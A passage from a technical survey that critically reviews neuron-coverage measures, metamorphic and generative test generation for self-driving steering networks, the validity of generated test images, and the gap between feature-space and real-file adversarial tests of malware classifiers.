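They varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 100,000, along with the attack, its settings and the layers it targeted, and generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. The eight networks were four that read digits, two that classify small colour photographs, and two versions of DAVE-2. They then checked whether suites with higher coverage did better on defect detection, naturalness and output impartiality. Defect detection was the share of images on which the attack succeeded. They measured naturalness with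 two standard scores from research on image generators, and left out the digits because the scores suit photographs. Output impartiality was how evenly the network's answers spread across the possible classes.

They calculated 64 correlations between each property and coverage. They called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7, where 1 is a perfect one.

| Property | Strong and positive | Negative |
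|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong positive results for defect detection came from one digit network under one attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of zero, the same network and attack gave a correlation of −0.67. A tester could therefore conclude that coverage helps or hurts depending on the threshold, which has no correct value.

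The 33 negative results are weaker evidence against neuron coverage than they seem. Most were weaker than −0.3, and eight of the 64 combinations gave no correlation. For the original DAVE-2 design, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. For the second version, they were between −0.10 and zero under one attack and missing under the other. The steering results also depend on a crude definition of an error. Harel-Canada and colleagues divided the steering angle into two-degree bins and counted an answer as wrong if it fell into a different bin, so a tiny change near the edge of a bin could count as an error.

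The experiment does clearly show that attacks succeed less often when the search puts more weight on coverage. They succeeded on 65% of images on average when $\lambda$ was 0, 53% when it was 1, and 35% when it was 100,000. The search can change each image only by a limited amount, and the changes that activate inactive neurons usually aren't the ones that cause errors. The fall in naturalness also makes sense, since strange images easily produce unusual activations.

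The impartiality results suggest that coverage doesn't usually lead to more varied failures, since the wrong answers rarely spread over more classes. This matters because a defender of coverage could argue that its purpose is to find different kinds of failure, which the failure counts above don't measure.

The study doesn't show whether a set of ordinary road frames with high coverage finds more faults than one with low coverage, because all its test suites came from adversarial attacks. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation but do not call coverage useless. They warn specifically against making coverage the objective when generating tests.

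### A measure without thresholds

If thresholds cause so much trouble, an obvious response is to get rid of them. Yuan and colleagues did this in 2023 with Neural Coverage, or NLC. They argued that a good measure should use the continuous output of each neuron, take account of how neurons vary together, and need no settings. For a layer $l$ with $m$ neurons, NLC averages the absolute values of all the entries in the covariance matrix:

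$$NLC_l = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |cov(n_i, n_j)|$$

The covariance of two neurons is large in magnitude when their outputs vary a lot and tend to move in the same or opposite directions. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, NLC did better than the older measures.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC isn't really a measure of coverage. Take a layer with a single neuron, and two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Now add two tests that produce +5 and −5. The variance becomes

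$$\frac{100 + 100 + 25 + 25}{4} = 62.5$$

The tester has kept all the earlier tests and added more, but the score has dropped by more than a third. Adding tests can't lower code coverage or threshold-based neuron coverage, because a line that has been executed once, or a neuron that has exceeded the threshold once, stays covered.

Yuan and colleagues knew about the problem and proposed ignoring any test that would lower the score. This makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and the other two tests are ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and it rises to 62.5 when +10 and −10 are added.

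To see how much this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times and recalculated NLC after each shuffle, using three networks on each of two image collections. The gap between the highest and lowest score ranged from 0.84% to 4.22% on the simpler collection and from 7.46% to 10.42% on the harder one. These gaps are far smaller than in the four-test example, but they could easily hide the difference between two good test suites.

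They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total score in every network they tried, so the sum reflects little of the other layers. NLC has no maximum either, so a tester can't tell how much is left to cover or when to stop. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead because it better captures the shape of the distribution, but they acknowledge that it would still fall when some tests are added. They accept that NLC could guide a search for new inputs if someone fixes the problem of falling scores.

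Kim and colleagues also question how researchers judge coverage measures. Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 real images must be more diverse than 10,000 made by adding noise to 100 of them, and marked down any measure that ranked the noisy set higher. However, by one measure of the network's activations, 100 well-chosen images keep most of the diversity of the full set. Researchers also tend to use adversarial examples as their only faults, although developers worry just as much about mistakes in the training code or settings. Kim and colleagues would rather plant such mistakes and check which tests expose them.

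### Coverage on language models

Ren and colleagues compared seven coverage measures, including plain neuron coverage, the boundary measures and NLC, on language models built on the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots. The models were released between 2018 and 2023, and the largest had seven billion parameters. The study did not test driving models, but it distinguishes coverage that responds to errors from coverage that responds only to unfamiliar inputs, which earlier work often confused.

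The experiment started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added 5,000 altered copies that it got wrong. Coverage rose on nearly every measure. Adding copies with similar but harmless alterations, which did not change the model's answer, raised coverage almost as much. In one example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" was harmless, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed the answer. In GPT-type models, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless alterations and by 22.1 with the harmful ones. Averaged over all measures and model types, the gap was about 0.3 points.

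The gap was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons where coverage had room to change, so coverage is probably related to errors, but too weakly to be useful. A tester who sees coverage rise by 20 points learns that the new inputs are unusual, but almost nothing about whether the model handles them correctly.

Coverage did much better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues built sets of texts from one class, larger sets from the same class, and equally large sets from two classes. The scores rose in the expected order in 30 of 33 cases. When they compared real texts with slightly altered copies of a few texts, the scores matched the expected order in 26 of 33 classification cases. NLC accounted for three of the seven failures. This second result is less convincing because it relies on the kind of assumed ranking that Kim and colleagues criticise.

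The last experiment tested whether coverage helps generate failures. A fuzzer made random changes to 1,000 texts, such as replacing words with synonyms, until it had produced 10,000 new ones. In the guided versions, it also kept any text that increased coverage as a starting point for further changes.

| Guidance | Texts that fooled the model, out of 10,000 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
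| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | about 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | about 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | about 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | about 265 seconds |

Plain neuron coverage found 15 more failures than random changes did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The boundary measures helped more, and all three together increased the number of failures by 29%. The comparison uses the same number of texts for each method, but the guided methods took longer. The unguided fuzzer could have used that extra time to produce more texts, so the gain per minute is smaller than the gain shown in the table and could disappear.

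The two searches use coverage differently, which probably explains why the fuzzer gained from it while Harel-Canada and colleagues found fewer failures as they pushed for coverage. In their search, each change to the image has to serve two goals, and progress on one can hinder the other. The fuzzer makes its changes at random and uses coverage only to choose which results to build on, so it loses little except computing time. Neither study found that plain neuron coverage reliably leads to more failures.

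### Where coverage is still useful

The best-supported use of coverage is to check whether a test set is varied. Ren and colleagues suggest using it to choose which examples to label when there's only money to label a few. A driving team could do the same with its recordings, where thousands of frames of the same empty motorway add little. The team can calculate coverage without labels, before paying anyone to look at the frames.

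Boundary coverage can also point to conditions that the training data missed. If frames recorded at night push many neurons outside their training range, the team has a good reason to collect and label more night driving. It still has to check the steering separately, since unusual activations don't necessarily cause a wrong turn. It also has to look at the images, because generated ones that no camera could take can raise coverage too.

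For any of these uses, the team should fix the threshold and the definition of a neuron in advance and compare scores only within one network. It should also report each layer's score separately, as Kim and colleagues recommend, so that a large change in one layer doesn't hide what happens in the rest. A target such as 90% coverage is harder to justify, because no study here links a particular score to a particular failure rate, and a search set to reach 90% can do so with pictures that are useless as tests.

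## Altered road images: how errors are judged and whether the images are valid

A generated road image is useful as a test if a camera could have taken it and the tester knows roughly how a car should steer in it. DeepXplore limits how the search may change the pixels, which is meant to keep the images realistic, and compares the outputs of different networks to judge the steering. Later tools need only one network because they are based on the assumption that the right steering stays nearly the same when only the weather or the light changes.

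### DeepXplore's three image changes

The lighting constraint brightens or darkens the whole image evenly, so it only roughly imitates dusk, which also brings headlights, long shadows and grainier images.

To imitate an object that blocks part of the camera's view, a second constraint allows changes only inside one rectangle, which the search may place anywhere. The software calculates the gradient for the whole picture but uses only the part inside the rectangle. It changes each pixel there according to that pixel's own gradient, so the result can be a patch of coloured noise tuned to confuse one network, which doesn't look much like a leaf or a sticker. An object stuck to a real lens would also be too close to be in focus, so it would look more like a soft shadow.

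The third constraint imitates dirt on the lens with many small dark squares. The search picks a square and averages the gradient inside it. If the average is negative, darkening the square should help cause a disagreement, so the search darkens it. If the average is positive, brightening would help, but dirt doesn't brighten a picture, so the search leaves the square unchanged and tries another.

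These constraints limit the kind of change but not its total size. A search can darken a picture a little at a time, obeying the lighting constraint at every step, until nothing is visible. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, found that the lighting change turned some images almost completely white or black. They suggest limiting the total distance from the seed.

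### A rule in place of a label

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, which tests one steering network at a time and doesn't use the gradient. It applies nine ready-made changes to recorded frames. Adjusting brightness adds a constant to every pixel, and adjusting contrast multiplies every pixel by a constant. Four geometric changes shift, enlarge, slant or rotate the frame. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, and Photoshop filters add fog and rain. DeepTest can also combine changes, keeping the combinations that activate new neurons.

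To decide whether the network's answer is wrong, DeepTest uses a metamorphic relation, a rule on how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. In its simplest form, the rule for steering is

$$|f(\tau(x)) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the original frame, $\tau(x)$ is the altered copy, $f$ is the network's steering angle and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. For example, suppose a human driver steered 5° left on some frame. The network steers 7° left on the same frame and 4° right on a foggy copy, a change of 11°. A tolerance of 10° raises an alarm. A tolerance of 20° doesn't, although the network is now turning the wrong way.

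A tight tolerance causes false alarms instead. Suppose the network wrongly steers 16° left on the clear frame and correctly steers 5° left in the fog. The change is again 11°, so a tolerance of 10° flags the correct steering in the fog as an error.

Tian and colleagues avoid this second problem by comparing the altered frame with the human driver's recorded angle:

$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \cdot MSE_{orig}$$

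Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the human's angle for frame $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle on the altered copy, and $MSE_{orig}$ is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered frames. The tester chooses $\lambda$. This check compares one output with a label instead of comparing two outputs, so it is arguably not a metamorphic relation. It also needs a recorded human angle for every frame.

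DeepTest divides angles by 25°, the largest in the Udacity data, so the human's angle of 5° left becomes 0.20 and the network's angle of 4° right in the fog becomes −0.16. The squared difference is 0.36², or about 0.13. Chauffeur, one of the networks in the experiment, has a reported mean squared error of 0.06. The bound is $\lambda$ times that error, so the difference exceeds it and raises an alarm at $\lambda = 2$, where the bound is 0.12, but not at $\lambda = 3$, where it is 0.18.

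The other two networks, Rambo and Epoch, also came from Udacity's steering contest, where Rambo finished second, Chauffeur third and Epoch sixth. The table below shows how the number of reported errors across all three networks falls as $\lambda$ rises. The second column shows how far the rule allows Chauffeur to deviate from the human driver, assuming its reported error is accurate.

| λ | Allowed deviation | Errors, simple changes | Errors, fog | Errors, rain |
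|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 2 | 8.7° | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

Tian and colleagues use $\lambda = 5$ for their main results. At that setting, Chauffeur could steer 8° right where the human steered 5° left without the test reporting an error. That is very lenient for a car on a real road, but a strict rule would leave the tester with tens of thousands of small deviations to sort through, many of them presumably harmless.

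The rule also allows larger deviations for less accurate networks. Epoch's mean squared error is 0.10 and Rambo's is 0.05, so at $\lambda = 5$ Epoch may deviate by 17.7° and Rambo by 12.5°. The error counts can't show which network is safer, because each network has a different error threshold.

### What DeepTest counted

At $\lambda = 5$, DeepTest reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours, made up of the 330, 4,448 and 741 in the table and 820 from combined changes. (The running text swaps the totals for fog and rain, but the paper's two tables agree.) Rambo produced 4,112 of these errors, or 65%, under the fog filter alone. Chauffeur had 201 errors in fog and Epoch had 135. The large total is mostly evidence that Rambo fails under this particular fog effect.

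Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 to be false positives, cases where the network's steering was safe. False positives made up about 2% of the reported errors overall, but 8% of those from the simple changes. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of check is subjective. It also doesn't measure how many real errors the rule missed, because that would require looking at the images that passed.

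For the simple changes, DeepTest filters out cases where the original steering angle may no longer be right. It discards a change, such as a 30° rotation, if the network's average error on the altered frames is much higher than on the originals. This makes sense for rotation, but it can hide real faults. If a network steers badly on every brightened frame, its average error will rise and the filter will discard brightening. DeepTest doesn't apply the filter to fog, rain or combined changes, which is probably one reason they account for 95% of the reported errors.

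A more basic problem with the geometric changes is that a picture shifted to one side looks like the view from a car that has drifted in its lane, so the right response may be to steer back. Bojarski and colleagues trained DAVE-2 to do this, but under DeepTest's rule a network could be marked wrong for it. One of the false positives that Tian and colleagues show is a frame shifted by 50 pixels in each direction.

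Retraining Epoch on some of the foggy and rainy frames reduced its mean squared error from 0.18 to 0.10 on other foggy frames and from 0.13 to 0.07 on other rainy ones, without increasing it on the originals. However, the training and test frames were a random split of the same recording, with the same Photoshop effects. Epoch learned to handle those effects, but the improvement may not extend to real fog.

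### Weather from a generative network

In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) object that DeepTest's pictures are unrealistic. Its fog looks like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and its rain is lines drawn over a dry scene. If a network fails on such a picture, the tester can't tell whether the network or the picture is at fault.

DeepRoad presents a tool of the same name that learns what bad weather looks like from real footage. The tool was trained on sunny Udacity frames and on 1,000 frames each of heavy snow and hard rain from YouTube videos. Training doesn't require pictures of the same road in both kinds of weather, which would be very hard to find. For each kind of weather, the system has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a generator, which turns the list back into a picture. Training pushes both encoders to describe the same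 scene with the same numbers. To make a snowy copy of a sunny frame, DeepRoad compresses it with the sunny encoder and rebuilds it with the snowy generator.

Two further parts of the training keep the pictures plausible. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are named for this contest. The system must also turn a sunny picture into a snowy one and back again so that the result is as close as possible to the original, which discourages it from moving the road.

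DeepRoad uses the simple metamorphic relation, so it compares the network's two answers with each other and needs no human angles. Zhang and colleagues tested three Udacity networks and counted the frames on which steering changed by more than a given tolerance:

| Network and weather | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Chauffeur, snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
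| Rwightman, snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Autumn, rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur, rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman, rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Chauffeur and Rwightman show fewer large changes than small ones, as expected. Autumn's results in rain look suspicious because every change above 10° is also above 40°. Steering angles in the Udacity data stay within 25° either way, so on 5,279 frames Autumn's output would have had to swing from near one limit to near the other or fall outside the range of the data.

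Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn is less stable because it doesn't use earlier frames as Chauffeur does. But Autumn starts by calculating optical flow, the apparent movement between frames. DeepRoad converts frames one at a time, and nothing in its training keeps the rain consistent from one frame to the next. Autumn might be treating flickering rain as movement, in which case many of these failures would come from the test rather than from a weakness Autumn would show in real rain. Zhang and colleagues don't check whether this happens.

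They judge realism by showing examples next to YouTube frames and don't report the number of false positives. Their images look better than DeepTest's, but that is weak evidence that thousands of them are valid.

The relation is also misleading when used alone, because consistency in bad weather is useful only if the network already steers well in good weather. A network that always steered straight ahead would have no inconsistencies. Rwightman was the most consistent of the three networks, but the other two ranked higher in the Udacity contest.

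### How many generated tests are invalid

An input is invalid if it falls outside the range the system is meant to handle, or if nobody can tell its correct label. Riccio and Tonella distinguish validity from realism. A heavily edited photograph of a dog may look artificial, but it is still valid for an animal classifier if people can see that it shows a dog. Label preservation matters just as much for testing. If a valid image shows something different from the seed, an output counted as an error may be correct.

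Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, measured validity automatically with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. A pair trained on digits rebuilds digits well and most other things badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests that an image is unlike the training data. For handwritten digits, they set the cut-off where it best separated digits from pictures of clothing.

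They applied this validator to three test generators and eight networks, four that read handwritten digits and four that read house numbers. On average, it judged 42% of the generated tests invalid, but the rate varied widely. For DeepXplore on handwritten digits, it rejected more than 90% of the tests made with the rectangle and less than 1% of those made with the small dark squares. For the lighting change, it rejected 94% and 63% of the tests for two networks and less than 1% for the other two. It also rejected every test from a third tool, DeepConcolic, which raised the average considerably.

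The figure for dark squares is probably low because the handwritten digits are white on a black background, so the squares can change only the digit itself, rather than because the squares imitate dirt well. On house numbers, which have backgrounds of many colours, dark squares produced more invalid tests on average than the lighting change did.

Invalid tests can also inflate neuron coverage. On a small digit network with 52 neurons, DeepXplore's first 100 valid tests gave a coverage of 0.692, or 36 neurons. Adding the first 100 invalid tests raised it to 0.808, or 42 neurons. Some of this rise may come from doubling the number of tests, as Dola and colleagues didn't compare it with the effect of adding another 100 valid ones. But the invalid tests reached 0.673 on their own, so neuron coverage doesn't distinguish valid tests from invalid ones.

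The 42% figure is uncertain. Dola and colleagues found that the validator's own error rates were between 0.3% and 6.2%, but they measured them on easy cases, such as telling digits from clothes. Deciding whether a slightly noisy 5 is still a valid 5 is much harder. When they repeated the experiment with another kind of generative model, it gave very different answers on some tests. For DLFuzz on handwritten digits, the first validator rejected between 36% and 46% of tests for three networks and less than 1% for the fourth. The second rejected all of the tests. They conclude that the generators do produce invalid tests, but that the number depends on the validator.

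All of these experiments used pictures of digits, so the 42% isn't an estimate for road images.

### What people see in the pictures

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators, modifying DeepXplore to search for errors in a single network. They paid 220 assessors on a crowdsourcing platform to say what each generated picture showed, or that it showed nothing relevant. Two assessors looked at each picture, and the researchers discarded the pictures on which the two disagreed about validity.

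Among the other generators, DLFuzz makes small changes to pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal description that a generative network uses to draw a picture. DeepJanus traces a digit as a line drawing and moves the points that control its shape. The table gives the share of pictures that people considered valid, then the share of those that still showed the original digit.

| Generator | Handwritten: valid | Handwritten: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept |
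|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Most of the pictures were valid, but many no longer showed the digit they started with. On house numbers, the five generators kept the label only 38% of the time on average. The problem was clearest with Sinvad. People accepted 90% of its house numbers as valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, so only about 8% of its images exposed real errors by the network. Most of the others showed a convincing new digit, and the network was counted as wrong for not giving the original label.

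DeepXplore was best at preserving labels on house numbers. Multiplying its two figures gives about 61% real errors there and about 75% on handwritten digits. DLFuzz failed to preserve the label half the time on house numbers, although its changes are supposed to be too small to affect it. Some of these failures may be misreadings, since house-number images are small and blurry. All the digit seeds were fives, and other digits may be easier or harder to change by accident.

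The same study casts doubt on automatic validators. The two assessors agreed on 93 of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, accepting 75 and rejecting 18. The validator from Dola and colleagues rejected 65 of the 75, probably because DeepXplore had turned the plain black background slightly grey, which people ignore. It also accepted all 18 that the assessors had rejected, so it matched their judgement on only 10 of the 93 pictures.

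That was its worst result. Across all generators and datasets, this validator and a second one, SelfOracle, agreed with people 78% of the time. On everyday photographs they agreed with people 87% of the time, but only because both accepted every picture and most were valid. Riccio and Tonella explain that a model trained on a huge variety of photographs learns to rebuild almost any texture, including those in a meaningless jumble. Road images probably resemble everyday photographs more than digits, so a validator for them could easily have the same weakness. SelfOracle was originally designed for driving systems, but this study included no road images.

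To estimate how many generated road images are valid, testers should therefore still have people review a sample. The reviewers need to judge whether each image shows a road that a car could encounter and whether the original steering angle would still be safe there.

### Keeping the search close to the training data

Instead of throwing invalid tests away afterwards, Dola and colleagues tried to stop the search from producing them. They added the validator's score to DeepXplore's objective:

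$$obj(x) = obj_1(x) + \lambda \cdot p(x)$$

Here $obj_1$ is the original objective, $p(x)$ is the probability of the input under the generative model, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the search gives to staying close to the training data. At each step, the gradient now points towards images that cause errors and resemble the training data. The software saves an image only if it causes an error and its probability is above the validator's cut-off.

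With 200 seeds per network, the new search found 5.6 times as many valid tests as plain DeepXplore on handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many on house numbers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. The new search helped most where DeepXplore had done worst. On the smallest digit network, it raised the number of valid tests from 1 to 29. On one house-number network, it raised the number only from 12 to 17 and increased the running time from 65 to 97 minutes, so each valid test took slightly longer.

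These tests are all valid by definition, because the same model guides the search and checks the results. That model is a neural network that also makes errors, so a search that follows its gradient may find invalid pictures that it classifies as valid, just as the search finds pictures that the network under test gets wrong. Dola and colleagues didn't ask people to check the results.

A more serious problem for driving is that the repaired search avoids whatever is rare in the training data. Both Udacity recordings that Zhang and colleagues used were made in sunshine. A validator trained only on those would probably reject a real photograph of a snow-covered road, an overturned lorry or a flooded street, and the search would avoid anything like it. Testing is supposed to find these corner cases, but a low probability under the model doesn't distinguish them from pictures that no camera could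 take.

One solution is to train the validator on far more varied driving footage than the network was trained on. Snowy images would then count as valid even if the network's training data had none. This should help with common kinds of bad weather, although no dataset will include every unusual event on the road.

Dola and colleagues propose another answer: build the validator into the finished system, so that the system returns an error instead of a prediction when the validator rejects an input as too unfamiliar. Engineers would then test the network only on inputs that the validator accepts, and test the validator separately on a wider range. This is sensible for a program that reads digits, because a person can read the ones it rejects. If snow caused an error in a car at speed, the car would also need a safe way to slow down or stop.

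### Road scenes from diffusion models

Many researchers have now moved from GANs to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Such a model can start from pure noise, or from a road photograph with noise added, and remove the noise step by step, guided by a text prompt such as "heavy snow at night". It can make changes that simple filters can't, but it may also alter the road itself.

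One way to prevent this is to specify where everything goes in the image. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes tests for an object detector that use a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, trained further on real road scenes. A segmentation map, which marks the area each kind of object occupies, guides the generated image. If the image matches the map, the tester already knows roughly where the cars are and doesn't have to label it.

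However, edited images don't always match the instructions given to the model. In *OD-RASE* (2026), experts checked road photographs that a diffusion model had edited to show proposed improvements, such as brighter lane markings. They judged 54% of the edits fully faithful to the instructions, 23% partly faithful and 23% not faithful at all. The images were meant to help road planners, not to test cars, and an unfaithful edit may still be a valid road image. But a tester who used a model this unreliable to generate foggy scenes couldn't assume that every scene contained the right fog.

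The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports similar problems with driving scenarios. Several studies found that diffusion models produced unrealistic or flawed output, and text prompts may be unreliable when the exact details of an object matter. In one case, a simulated car that was supposed to endanger the vehicle under test crashed into other traffic before reaching it. Another study added a GAN after the diffusion model to make the images more consistent.

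Ratings of realism are more encouraging. *HG-Lane* (2026) presents a generator that adds bad weather and difficult lighting to lane pictures and reuses the original lane labels. Twenty people rated its pictures 4.15 out of 5 on average, against 3.75 for the older GAN-based method CycleGAN and 2.35 for Stable Diffusion. A score of 4.15 may be close to the practical maximum, because in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), 100 people gave real road photographs only 3.98 and simulated ones 3.89. The two studies used different pictures and raters, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, and people in the second study saw each picture for only three seconds.

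A realistic picture can still have the wrong label. *HG-Lane* checks for this by running a lane detector on the new pictures and comparing its output with the original labels. The detector's F1 score, which falls when it misses lanes or reports lanes that aren't there, was 88.5 out of 100 on *HG-Lane*'s pictures, 81.5 on CycleGAN's and 69.0 on Stable Diffusion's. *HG-Lane* treats a high score as a sign of good pictures, which is reasonable for making training data.

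For testing, a low value of the same score is ambiguous. The generator may have moved or erased the lanes, making the labels wrong, or the lanes may still be there and the detector may miss them in the fog, which is the failure a tester wants to find. Choosing the generator with the highest score could therefore favour pictures that are too easy. To separate the two explanations, a tester could ask people to mark the lanes on a sample of the altered pictures, without showing them the originals, and compare their lines with the old labels.

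## Malware classifiers: permitted changes and what the tests show

Most changes to the features that a malware classifier reads produce a feature list that no working app or document would have. Changing a few hundred pixels in a photograph, by contrast, always produces another picture, even if no camera could have taken it. A tester therefore has to restrict the search more tightly for malware than for road images. It is also harder to tell what a failure means for the antivirus software people use.

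### How an app or a PDF becomes a list

Pei and colleagues took their apps from Drebin, a public collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. Each app becomes a list of 545,333 ones and zeros. Some record what the app declares in its manifest, the file that lists its components and the permissions it requests. Others record what the code contains, such as particular network addresses.

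The researchers represented each PDF as 135 numbers. They trained the classifiers on 17,205 PDFs from Contagio, an online malware archive, and tested them on 5,000 benign files crawled from Google and 5,000 malicious files from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products.

All these features are static, meaning the extraction program reads the file without running it. Pei and colleagues trained all six networks themselves, using three designs from *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) for the apps and their own designs for the PDFs. They didn't test any commercial detector.

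Some of the app networks were also weak. Malware is so rare in the Drebin collection that a program that called every app benign would be right about 95.7% of the time. The three networks scored 98.6%, 96.8% and 92.7%, so the last was less accurate than that program. It may still be more useful, since it presumably catches some malware, but we can't tell from accuracy alone.

### What the search could change, and what it found

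For apps, DeepXplore may add manifest features but not remove them, because removing a permission could stop part of the app from working. It leaves the code features alone, so the program itself stays the same. At each step, the search considers only manifest features with a positive gradient and switches them from zero to one.

For PDFs, Pei and colleagues used limits that earlier researchers had set for each feature. These limits are necessary, but they don't ensure that the values are consistent with each other. A PDF with many more objects must also be longer, for example, so a set of values can stay within every limit and still describe a file that can't exist. Pei and colleagues show feature values before and after the search, but they don't describe rebuilding any of the files and opening them.

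They used 2,000 seeds for each network:

| Network | Neurons in hidden layers | Accuracy | Difference-inducing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| App 1 | 200, 200 | 98.60% | 2,000 |
| App 2 | 50, 50 | 96.82% | 2,000 |
| App 3 | 200, 10 | 92.66% | 2,000 |
| PDF 1 | 200, 200 | 96.15% | 1,103 |
| PDF 2 | 200, 200, 200 | 96.25% | 789 |
| PDF 3 | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 96.47% | 1,253 |

The perfect score on apps is less alarming than it sounds because the rule doesn't limit how many features the search may add. Suppose a network gives odds of 150 to 1 that an app belongs to one class, and each added feature cuts those odds by a tenth. After 48 additions, the odds are about even. With so many features to choose from, a long enough search will nearly always reach that point. The score also can't show which network is better, because every network fails on every seed. The number of features the search had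 to add would be more informative.

The counts also don't separate missed malware from false alarms. In a random sample of 2,000 Drebin apps, only about 86 would be malicious, so most of the disagreements would be about harmless apps. Pei and colleagues write that their test sets have similar numbers of each class, which is true of the PDFs but doesn't fit the totals they give for Drebin.

### Feature space and problem space

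In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) distinguish the feature space from the problem space to explain what a test on lists of numbers misses. The feature space contains every list that the classifier could read, while the problem space contains the actual files. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns a file $z$ into its list, $x = \varphi(z)$.

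For images, the input space and the feature space are nearly the same, because each pixel is a number that the tester can set independently. Software can be converted to a list of features, but the list can't be reliably converted back, because many apps can produce the same list and many lists correspond to no app. The conversion also has no gradient, so a tester can't carry the gradient calculation back from the list to the file.

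Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a changed file to be valid. Software must be able to make the change automatically, and the program must still do what it did before. The file must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of unused code. No general method can prove that two programs behave identically, so they check for changes in behavior by running tests on both the original and the changed program.

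These conditions bring in changes that the search didn't ask for, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If the search wants to change the list by $\delta$, the real file usually gives

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $z'$ is the changed file and $\eta$ contains the side effects.

Suppose a classifier flags an app when its score is above zero, and a malicious app scores 1.0. The search finds that adding one feature would lower the score by 1.5, to −0.5, so the classifier would miss the app. In a real app, though, the component behind that feature requires another component, which raises the score by 0.8. The rebuilt app scores 0.3, and the classifier still flags it. If the second component had lowered the score by 0.8 instead, the rebuilt app would score −1.3, and the classifier would miss it by a wider margin than the search predicted.

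Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a changed file can fool the classifier only if some permitted change to the file's feature list would fool it. They also prove the converse, provided the file can be altered to produce every permitted list exactly. This condition is roughly true of images but seldom of software.

DeepXplore's failure rate in feature space is not necessarily an upper limit on the failures that real files could cause. For a single classifier, it would be an upper limit if the search never missed a solution and its rules allowed every change that can be made to a real file. But DeepXplore follows the gradient from one starting point, so it can miss solutions, and it does not modify the code features, although real malware changes its code all the time.

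The 2,000 failures per app network could just as easily overstate what a deployed product would miss. Some of the lists may match no working file, and Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a product can undo additions to the manifest by detecting permissions that the app never uses. A deployed product will also have different features and training data, and other ways to catch malware, so the count is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what it would miss.

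### Failures that come with time

A malware classifier can also get worse without anyone searching for its weaknesses, because both malware and ordinary software keep changing. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that researchers had overlooked this and that published scores of up to 0.99 were inflated. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested two classifiers on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. The original Drebin detector adds up weighted features, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features.

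They measured the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84 when data from all five years was mixed together and random portions were used for testing. When trained on 2014 data and tested on each month of the next four years, they averaged only 0.50 and 0.49. Drebin's average fell from 0.75 over the first three months to 0.14 over the last three.

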